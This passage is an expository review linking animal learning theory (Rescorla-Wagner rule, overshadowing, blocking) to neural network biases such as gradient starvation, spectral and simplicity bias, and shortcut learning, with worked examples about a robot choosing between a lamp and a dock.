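| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Many | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

On every trial, the more salient cue gains four times as much strength as the other. Learning stops when their strengths add up to 1, which leaves them at 0.8 and 0.2 however long the training continues. Psychologists call this overshadowing, and Pavlov described it in dogs. Competition can therefore turn a difference in learning speed into a lasting preference, even though both cues are perfectly reliable.

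The same equation describes how a simple neural network learns. As the textbook chapter *Learning to predict* shows, the rule is gradient descent on squared error. Take a linear network, which multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results, and let its loss be

L = ½(λ − Σwx)².

The slope of L with respect to one weight is −x(λ − Σwx), so gradient descent changes that weight by ηx(λ − Σwx), where η is the step size. If x is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with η in place of αβ.

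In such a network, salience can come from the size of an input. A cue with input x and weight w contributes wx to the prediction, and each step changes this contribution by ηx² times the error, where η is the step size. Doubling an input therefore makes its contribution grow four times as fast. If the robot's network receives an input of 2 for the lamp and 1 for the dock, a step size of 0.1 gives them effective saliences of 0.4 and 0.1, so the lamp would contribute 80% of the prediction.

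The Rescorla-Wagner rule also applies to some reinforcement learning. Many agents use a method called temporal difference learning to estimate how much reward will follow from their situation. *Learning to predict* shows that with a linear network, this method is identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule if the agent considers only immediate reward.

### Blocking

In his best-known experiment, Leon Kamin first taught a group of rats that a noise signalled a shock to the feet. He then presented the noise and a light together, again followed by shock, to these rats and to a control group without the earlier training. When he tested the light alone, the control rats strongly feared it, but the rats that already feared the noise responded only weakly, although both groups had experienced the light and shock together equally often. Kamin called this blocking and proposed that animals learn only when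 something surprises them.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this result. After the first stage, the noise's associative strength is close to 1, so the prediction error is close to 0 and the light gains almost nothing. The light's salience makes little difference because the rule multiplies it by this error. A cue with a salience of 0.1 can therefore block one with a salience of 0.4 if the animal learns about the less salient cue first.

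The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when a reward follows them. Suppose an animal learns separately that a tone and a light each signal one food pellet, then receives a single pellet after both together. The two strengths add up to 2, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. Rescorla confirmed the general prediction in 1970, when animals responded less to each cue after extra trials in which the consequence followed both cues together. This effect, called overexpectation, is hard to explain if pairing alone strengthens an association.

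Blocking has proved less dependable than textbooks suggest. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 experiments with mice and rats, none of which found a significant blocking effect. The experiments used fear conditioning and food rewards, took place in laboratories in Belgium and California, and closely followed published procedures. They were all the animal blocking studies that the senior researcher had run or supervised since 2004, except two early failures whose details were missing, so selective reporting cannot explain the result. The combined data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was.

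The last experiment used 60 rats and copied a published study as closely as possible. At the test, rats in both groups barely responded to the light. Further training showed that they could learn about it, so the sound that accompanied it had probably competed with it and overshadowed it equally in both groups, which means that the sound's head start made no difference.

Soto argued in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, the paired cues came from the same sense, such as two sounds. Animals may treat two similar cues as a new whole instead of adding up what they know about each. What they learned about the first sound would then carry over only partly to the pair, leaving some prediction error that lets them learn about the second. In three other experiments, the control animals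 responded so little that blocking could hardly have produced a weaker response.

In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied that other laboratories had found blocking with cues from the same sense. Soto's preferred models predict no blocking only if animals treat the pair of cues as entirely new, and the animals' responses during training gave little sign of this. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) instead blamed the team's methods, including the salience of their cues and their reliance on one kind of control group. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* reports that blocking has also failed in humans, not just rodents, in a study of healthy adults who navigated a virtual maze.

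Neither side denies that blocking exists, and Soto notes that the Rescorla-Wagner rule rests on a range of competition effects, including overshadowing and overexpectation. The dispute does not affect linear networks, where blocking follows from the algebra, but it matters for networks with hidden layers (layers between input and output). Like the animals Soto discusses, these networks can represent a pair of cues as something other than the sum of its parts, and when they do, blocking should be weaker.

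### Gradient starvation in deep networks

Deep networks show a related effect called gradient starvation. Once a network can classify its training examples correctly with one feature, those examples produce little gradient for learning other features.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated this with two classes of points on a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned to use both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them. The network now relied on horizontal position alone, although a curved boundary using both positions would arguably have matched the data better. Longer training did not change this, nor did a different optimiser, a different network layout or several standard techniques for preventing overfitting.

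Cues compete because of how the loss function works. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct label. With two classes, let z be the network's score in favour of the correct one. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its gradient with respect to z has magnitude 1/(1 + eᶻ). This is 0.5 when the network is undecided (z = 0). If one feature alone raises z to 5, the gradient shrinks to about 0.007, so the other features receive roughly one seventy-fifth of the original training signal.

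Networks can also learn a feature faster because it is more common. Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They analysed a class in which every example had one feature and only some also had a second, and proved that the common feature slows learning about the rarer one.

As in blocking, a feature that already predicts the answer leaves little error to drive learning about the others. But under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning stops when the strengths add up to λ. Cross-entropy has no such limit, because raising the correct answer's score always reduces the loss a little further. In principle, the network therefore keeps learning about the other features, but so slowly that the difference may not matter in practice.

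Deep networks can also make the competition more unequal. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's salience stays the same throughout training. If each cue instead reaches the output through two weights in a row, a and b, it contributes abx to the prediction. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so a contribution grows faster the larger it already is. In the lamp and dock example, with inputs of 2 and 1 and all weights starting at 0.1, training with small steps on squared error brings the contributions to about 0.93 and 0.07, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the single-layer network. If the weights start at 0.01, the lamp contributes more than 99% of the prediction.

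### The same rule inside an attention layer

Some language models apply the Rescorla-Wagner rule while they read. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its attention layers let it use information from earlier tokens. One type of attention layer, DeltaNet, stores this information in a grid of numbers, S. For each token, the layer computes a key k, which serves as a label, and a value v, the content to store under it. It then updates the grid:

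S ← S + βk(v − kS).

Here, kS is the value the grid already predicts for that key, so the layer stores only the difference between the new value and that prediction. In *Attention as Conditioning*, Qiao (2025) proved that this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule simply by substituting one set of symbols for the other: the key is the cue, the value is the consequence, the grid holds the associative strengths, and DeltaNet's β replaces the product αβ.

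The equation also gives the amount of blocking. If the layer stores a first cue p times at rate α before a second cue joins it, learning about the second cue falls by a fraction of 1 − (1 − α)ᵖ. At a rate of 0.1, ten pairings block 65% of the learning. Qiao then trained complete models on a general association task and measured blocking on a different scale. On one measure, blocking was 0.259 for DeltaNet and 0.020 for attention without error correction. Softmax attention, the standard type, showed no blocking. It keeps every earlier token, and the stored tokens do not prevent it from storing more.

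DeltaNet also shares a weakness of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If animals learn that two cues together signal food and then that the first cue alone does, they respond less to the second, as if they had inferred that it was redundant. This effect is called backward blocking. The rule cannot produce it because it updates only the strengths of cues that are present. Qiao proved that DeltaNet cannot produce it either, whereas a layer that finds the best fit to all its input so far can.

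These results concern what a model learns from a single text while its weights stay fixed. They do not show which goals the model will acquire through gradient descent.

### Why selective association needs a rate for each pair

So far, every example has had only one consequence. Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes the rule for several, with i standing for the cue and j for the consequence:

ΔVᵢⱼ = αᵢβⱼ(λⱼ − ΣVⱼ).

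Each cue has one rate, α, and each consequence has one rate, β, but no rate is specific to a pairing of cue and consequence. The product αβ therefore cannot explain Garcia and Koelling's crossover, for the same reason that the product of salience and strength, s × c, could not.

Competition between the cues does not make their shares depend on the consequence. When two cues are trained together from zero strength, β cancels out, and each cue's final share of the strength is its α divided by the sum of both αs. If taste gets 80% of the strength when the consequence is illness, it must also get 80% when the consequence is shock.

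Letting salience change with experience does not help either. Fixman and colleagues describe two families of models that do this. In Mackintosh's, animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted well, and in Pearce and Hall's, to cues with uncertain consequences. But Miller and Domjan found selective association after a single pairing, before the animals had a chance to learn which cue predicted what.

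*Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* argues instead that the Rescorla-Wagner model can capture how relevant a cue is, and gives taste and nausea as an example. In the paper's own experiment, people reached for targets, and tones and lights had little influence at first because they had no natural connection with reaching. A low learning rate α for these cues describes this well as long as the consequence stays the same. A second consequence for which the tones were more relevant would require a new α, which amounts to using a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and consequence.

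The simplest repair replaces the product αᵢβⱼ with a single number for each pair, ηᵢⱼ. One can then test for selective association by measuring the four rates and calculating

R = (η for taste and illness × η for light and shock) ÷ (η for taste and shock × η for light and illness).

Under the original rule, R is always 1, because the same four numbers appear in its numerator and denominator. In Domjan's one-trial experiments, only the matched pairs produced detectable learning, so R must be far greater than 1. This test can also detect an interaction too weak to cause a crossover. Suppose a robot learns about lamps and docks at rates of 0.4 and 0.1 when they bring reward, and 0.3 and 0.2 when they bring a penalty. It learns about lamps faster in both cases, but R is about 2.7, which no choice of α and β could produce.

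A network with hidden layers can learn different pairs at different rates, even with a single step size. In many networks, a cue activates some hidden units and leaves others at zero. The larger the weights from the active units to an output, the faster the network can learn to connect the cue with that output. Some of these weights may be positive and others negative, so they can cancel out, and the output before training may not show how fast the network can learn the connection. In a large network with random starting weights, however, the differences between pairs should mostly average out, so a strong preference for particular pairs would have to come from the network's design or earlier training.

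The experiments on competition in networks do not show such a preference. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, Vafidis and Rangel (2024) built a network modelled on cortical neurons. It learned 16 pairs of cues and consequences in about 32 presentations each, and it reproduced blocking, overshadowing and the effects of salience. But each cue and consequence was represented by a random code, so nothing in the design made one pairing more natural than another. The network therefore shows that competition can occur without selective association.

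Pezeshki and colleagues varied how easily a network could separate two classes but kept its task the same. Brown and Young likewise gave their maze agents the same reward for every target, so the objects' scores could reflect salience alone. The experiment never penalised an agent for touching a red cross, so an agent that found red crosses easy to seek but hard to avoid could have produced the same scores.

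## Why networks learn simple functions first

A linear network can favour the lamp over the dock because its input for the lamp is a larger number. A robot with a camera instead receives thousands of pixels, and its network has to compute from them where the lamp or the dock is. Finding the brightest patch is probably a simpler computation than recognising a charging dock from every angle. This difference matters because neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones.

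Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The counting explanation is that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. The speed explanation is that gradient descent removes the simple part of the error sooner. Both can be true, since the first is about which of several equally good solutions a network ends up with, and the second is about how many steps it needs to learn each one.

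### Counting the settings behind each function

A single artificial neuron can show how counting works. Suppose it takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies each by a weight, adds an adjustable offset, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If one draws the two weights and the offset uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the neuron outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48, or about 27%. It computes "and", outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, with probability 1/48, or about 2%. Always outputting 1 requires only a positive offset and weights that are not negative enough to outweigh it. For "and", the offset must be negative, and the weights must outweigh it together but not individually.

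Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis sampled a larger network in the same way in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). The network had seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If every function had been equally likely, they would almost certainly have seen no function twice. Instead, some appeared repeatedly, and the pattern of frequencies implied that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude.

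The common functions were all simple. The researchers measured simplicity by writing each function's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and calculating how much a standard compression method could shorten it. A string of all 0s compresses to almost nothing, while a random string hardly compresses at all. They used compressed length as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity itself.

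A bound from information theory links this description length to probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here, P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the function's approximate description length in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit halves the upper bound on P(f), so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

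The bound holds because anyone who knows how a network turns weights into functions could give a function with probability P a code of about log₂(1/P) bits, so more probable functions get shorter codes. A function that turns up once in 1,000 draws needs only about ten bits, plus the fixed number of bits that describe the network, so it cannot be very complex. But the bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, and some simple functions are rare. It also does not explain why a network has any bias. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out that the bound implies only that if there is a bias, it should favour simplicity. The evidence that real networks have a bias comes from the sampling.

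The strength of the bias matters too, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with a description length of K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If the probability of each one shrinks as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If the bias is slightly weaker, the network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one.

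Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by changing the strength of the bias. They used networks whose bias weakens when the random starting weights are more widely spread. Even the weakly biased network made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but it still produced mostly complex ones. They then trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes. On the other 64 inputs, the weakly biased network made far more errors than the strongly biased one when the correct function was simple. Both did badly when it was very complex. A third learner, which had no bias because it chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data, did no better than guessing. Friedl and colleagues assumed this same lack of bias among equally successful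 solutions in their impossibility proof.

The counting explanation needs evidence that training behaves like random sampling, because engineers train networks rather than drawing their weights at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, starting each from different random weights and stopping once it classified every training example correctly. They identified each network's function by how it classified a set of test examples, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often the same function would appear among randomly sampled networks that fitted the training data. The two frequencies agreed closely for several network designs and for both images and film reviews. Changing the training algorithm or the number of examples per step made only small differences.

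Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call a version of this idea the volume hypothesis, because the settings that produce a function fill some volume in the space of all possible weights. In their view, networks perform well on new data mainly because simple functions fill more of that space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) objects that volume alone doesn't explain this, because performance on new data depends on what the new data are. A large volume helps only if the functions that fill it suit the task. The objection applies equally to goals, since a robot that learns to seek bright patches may have found the function with the largest volume and still have the wrong goal.

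### How gradient descent reaches simple functions sooner

The speed explanation has its clearest form in very wide networks. Write f for the list of a network's outputs on its training examples, y for the correct outputs, and e = y − f for the errors. Let J be a table that records how much each output changes when each weight increases slightly. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by ηJᵀe, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The outputs then change by approximately

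Δf = J(ηJᵀe) = ηKe, where K = JJᵀ.

K is the neural tangent kernel. It has one entry for each pair of training examples, which measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also moves the output on the other. K normally changes as the weights do. In a very wide network, however, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data, so K stays almost the same throughout training. Treating many small steps as continuous time t gives

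de/dt = −ηKe.

Some patterns of error, called eigenvectors, keep their shape when K acts on them and change only in size. The factor by which K multiplies pattern i is its eigenvalue, λᵢ. Each pattern therefore shrinks independently of the others, and the error along pattern i is

eᵢ(t) = eᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt).

The function that extends such a pattern from the training examples to all possible inputs is an eigenfunction of the kernel.

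Suppose a network trains on two similar pictures, and a step on either one moves the output for that picture by 5.05 units and the output for the other by 4.95. The kernel formed by these numbers has two eigenvectors. In one, both outputs are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and the eigenvalue is 5.05 + 4.95 = 10. In the other, they are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, and the eigenvalue is 5.05 − 4.95 = 0.1. With step size η and eigenvalue λ, the error falls to 1% of its starting value after t steps, when ηλt reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. If the step size is 0.001, this takes about 460 steps for the shared error and 46,000 for the difference. If the correct answers are 1 and 0, the network soon outputs about 0.5 for both pictures, then spends most of its training learning to tell them apart.

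Functions that change sharply between similar inputs are therefore slow to learn. Researchers often describe functions as sums of waves. A smooth curve consists mainly of low-frequency waves, while a jagged one also needs high-frequency waves. Networks tend to learn the low frequencies first, which is called spectral bias. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) trained networks on sums of waves with different frequencies. The networks fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves were up to ten times as large. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high frequencies more, which suggests that complex functions need more finely adjusted weights. That would also make complex functions rarer under the counting explanation.

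The kernel also predicts how much longer higher frequencies take to learn. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), the learning time in wide two-layer networks grows as the square of the frequency. A wave of frequency 20 should therefore take about 100 times as long as a wave of frequency 2. The paper also found that removing the offsets from the units made some simple functions with odd frequencies impossible to learn, so a small design change can override the usual order of learning.

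In this analysis, training eventually removes the error in every pattern with a positive eigenvalue. Differences in learning speed become a preference when functions compete to fit the same labels, as cues do. Once a low-frequency function fits the labels, no error remains to drive the network towards a high-frequency one.

### Shortcuts as fast patterns

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies the kernel to shortcuts, which are easily extracted features that a model uses instead of the ones its designers intended. In one of the paper's datasets, the task is to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, but 95% of the training photographs show waterbirds against water or land birds against land. A network can therefore classify most of these photographs correctly using only the background.

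They first analysed a linear network whose training examples fall into groups. They proved that features pointing towards larger groups have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. If the shortcut works for most examples, those examples form the larger groups. The researchers then mapped which parts of each picture influenced the fastest features in a small image network. In pictures of birds, these features depended on the background. When the task was to recognise blonde hair in photographs of faces, the features depended more on the edges of the face and the background than on the hair.

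The larger groups also kept more influence after training. Suppose the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions, each at a distance of 1 from zero. If a group contains a share π of the examples, and the variance within the groups is s, the size of the weight on its direction is

w = π ÷ (s + π).

When one group has 95% of the examples and the other has 5%, a variance of 1 within each group gives the larger group about ten times the weight of the smaller one. With a variance of 0.01, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Shortcuts therefore persist in this model because examples within each group vary, as photographs of waterbirds do.

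This result also qualifies the explanation of gradient starvation as an effect of cross-entropy loss shrinking once a network is confident. Lim and colleagues used squared error, and the larger groups still dominated. A penalty on large outputs, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, left the relative weights unchanged under squared error.

To test a more realistic network, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the birds and the faces. They estimated availability, or how easily the network could learn a set of labels, by measuring how closely the labels aligned with the kernel's fastest-learned patterns. The shortcut labels aligned better than the correct labels. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels after inspecting the trained network's predictions, when they already knew what it had learned. The network had also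 been trained earlier on other images, which could have shaped its kernel. The result fits the theory but does not predict which shortcut a new network will learn.

### Why "simple" depends on the learner

Suppose a network has to decide whether a whole number from 0 to 127 is odd. If it receives the number as a single input, it has to learn a high-frequency function, because the correct answer changes 127 times across the range. If it receives the number as seven binary digits, it only has to copy the last digit. The second encoding makes the same task simple. Similarly, a robot whose sensors report the dock's coordinates directly might learn about the dock more easily than about the lamp.

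A network's design also affects how strongly it favours simple functions. Every hidden unit passes its total through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the frequencies in the functions that untrained networks with random weights computed. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With other activation functions, such as sine waves, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Two other common components pushed networks towards simple functions: connections that let information skip a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. *Neural Redshift* also tested a network built to have no preference for low frequencies.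 With random weights, its functions looked like television static, and training it produced nothing useful.

These differences affected what networks learned. In one task, a network had to add several whole numbers, divide the total by 10, 7 or 4, and classify the remainder as low or high. Dividing by a smaller number makes the answer change more often as the total increases. A ReLU network solved only the version with 10. It could fit the training examples for the other two perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier that controlled how complex a function each network tended to learn.

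The same multiplier could change which of two features a network used. Teney's team trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each beside a band of colour. Both the digit and the colour indicated the correct answer, and separate tests showed which one the network had learned. Networks with a preference for simple functions relied on the colour. At a moderate setting of the multiplier, networks became better at using the digit, but at higher settings they became worse again. The pictures stayed the same, so which feature was easier to learn depended partly on the network.

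The bias seems to come from a network's architecture rather than from the particular function it computes when training begins. Networks that favour complex functions also start with them, so the starting function could in principle explain these results. But when a simplicity-biased network started from weights that computed a complex function, training did not lead to complex solutions.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an algorithm to design activation functions for more than 20 datasets. The algorithm repeatedly trained networks with a candidate function and adjusted the function to improve their results on unseen examples. For image classification, the best functions closely resembled the ones engineers already use. For predicting numerical values and for tabular data, new activation functions improved accuracy by helping networks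 learn more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, the greatest gains came from learning a separate transformation for each input column before the data reached the network, which again shows that encoding matters. In tests where networks could use any of several image features, the activation function affected which ones they used.

### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

Most language models are transformers, networks built around attention layers. A useful measure of complexity for transformers is sensitivity, the number of input positions at which a single change would alter the output. Take a string of 30 bits. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, because the other 29 make no difference. Parity, which reports whether the number of 1s is even, has a sensitivity of 30, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority, which reports whether most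 of the bits are 1s, has an average sensitivity between these two, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

Transformers can in principle compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), but they have great difficulty learning it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this to how attention combines information. Attention averages over the input, so each bit in a long string has only a small influence. For every bit to affect the answer, layer normalisation has to magnify tiny differences by dividing by a number close to zero. A slight change in the weights disturbs that number and ruins the calculation. Hahn and Rofin proved that for long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will, on average, substantially change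 its answers. The weight settings that compute sensitive functions, those like parity whose output depends on every bit, are therefore isolated points, which makes them hard for training to find.

They also tested how transformers generalize to inputs they weren't trained on. They generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Across all the strings, the learned functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and sensitivity was lower when the transformers had trained on fewer strings.

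Parity becomes easy for a transformer that can write down intermediate results. It can then combine one bit at a time with the parity so far, so each step depends on only two bits. Recurrent networks, an older design that also processes a sequence step by step, learn parity easily without this help. How hard a function is can therefore depend on the architecture and on whether a transformer must answer at once or can work through the problem.

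A newer proof links this bias to how much of the space of possible weights computes each function. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) showed that once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, have at least some input strings where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it for all lengths have zero volume. The larger number of insensitive functions doesn't fully explain this result, because a function chosen completely at random has only about a 63% chance of having even one such string.

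But the theorem also rules out copying the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate input lengths. It describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and it cannot rank functions by how easily a model learns them on inputs of ordinary size.

Noise can strengthen the preference for insensitive functions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studied transformers trained on corrupted inputs, with labels computed from the clean ones. The most accurate guess is then usually a less sensitive function than the true one, because a rule that depends on many bits fails when any of them is wrong. The transformers generally failed to learn the true function. A robot with an unreliable camera could face a similar problem if it needs many small details to recognise the dock but only one large bright area to find the lamp.

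### Do these results apply to large networks?

Much of this evidence comes from networks unlike those in practical use. A function of seven bits is tiny compared with the functions a language model computes. The kernel derivation assumes a network so wide that its kernel never changes. A network of ordinary width can develop new features during training, which changes the kernel and can let the network quickly learn a pattern it would otherwise learn slowly. *Spectral methods* (2026), an overview of the field, accordingly says the kernel explains spectral bias only in certain situations.

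The best reply is that researchers have measured the same tendency directly in larger networks, without relying on either simplification. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern image classifiers, including ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports evidence that language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights learn simple statistics, such as how often each token occurs, before more complex ones. Size also made little difference in the seven-bit experiments, where Mingard and colleagues found that a calculation for infinitely wide networks closely matched the results from their small networks.

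Language models also favour simple patterns before any training. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) reports that untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, tended to generate strings of bits with short descriptions. Pretrained versions showed a stronger tendency, especially the larger ones. The increase after pretraining is weaker evidence for a bias in the architecture, because the models could have learned to reproduce the many repeated patterns in human writing.

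This reply establishes that large networks have a simplicity bias, but it does not establish that measures developed on small networks can identify which functions are simple for a large one. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that average sensitivity does not fully explain why the language models GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa rely on small parts of their input. Mingard's team also suspects that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that training adds to those present at the start. These experiments mostly concern classifiers and text predictors, not agents that choose actions.

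## When an easy feature beats a more reliable one

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers trained rats to find their way through a maze whose walls differed slightly in colour. The rats did surprisingly well, given how crudely they distinguish colours. They were telling the walls apart by the smell of the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

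The story is only an anecdote, which one of the paper's authors heard in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019. But rats in a published experiment had a similar shortcut available. They earned rewards for telling apart a square and a triangle of fixed size and position. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* notes that they could have done this by comparing the brightness of the lower part of each picture, although they did not rely on such simple properties alone.

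Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning, and its counterpart in neural networks is shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails on examples that differ systematically from that data. They demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement but performed at chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned locations rather than shapes.

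In that example, location and shape were equally reliable during training. A network can also learn a shortcut when the intended feature is more reliable.

### Texture against shape

The best-known shortcut in image recognition is texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed the pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

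The preference for texture came partly from the training photographs. The researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The original photographs could often be classified from small details alone. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of the original photographs, compared with 10% of the repainted ones.

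Later work disputes how strong the texture bias is. The test images had texture across the background as well as on the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose as researchers gradually restored a background they had whitened.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% after they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts of the object. People kept 76% with the finer grid. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

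Showing a network pictures with conflicting cues reveals which cue it follows, while removing a cue reveals how much it relies on that cue. A network could follow texture whenever texture conflicts with shape and still perform well when texture is removed. The background result also suggests that a cue gains influence simply by filling more of the picture.

### Separating reliability from ease

Researchers don't control how reliable or how easy each feature is in a collection of photographs, so Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial data in which they could set the two separately. They define a feature's predictivity, or reliability, as how often it agrees with the correct label in the training data, and its availability as how easily a model can extract it from the input.

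Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number varies around yμ with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign usually matches the label. A feature's predictivity is how often this happens, and it rises with μ, from 0.85 at a μ of 1.04 to 0.9 at 1.28. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's ranged from just above 0.5 up to 0.9.

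The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The multipliers α_s and α_c set availability. If α_s/α_c is 64, the shortcut takes up 64 times as much of the input's range as the core feature does, although its predictivity is unchanged.

Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because two imperfect clues are often better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If a_s is the share of answers that match the sign of the shortcut and a_c the share that match the sign of the core feature, their measure amounts to

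reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|,

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. If a network's answers match the shortcut on 90% of the grid and the core feature on 60%, its reliance is (2 × 0.9 − 1) − (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.6. If the best classifier matches the shortcut on 70% and the core feature on 80%, its reliance is −0.2, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.6 − (−0.2) = 0.8.

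The researchers trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples and averaged ten runs for each setting. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured this shortcut even when it was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53.

Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut in a test where its predictivity was 0.85 and the availability ratio was 64. At the predictivities used, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, so this bias made the networks less accurate. Linear networks showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear (ReLU) units was enough to produce it.

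The linear network in the lamp example did favour the larger input, but only because the lamp and the dock always appeared together, so many combinations of weights fitted the data equally well. In Hermann's data, the two features sometimes disagree, so only one combination gives the lowest squared error. A linear network can find it with enough training, whatever the size of the inputs.

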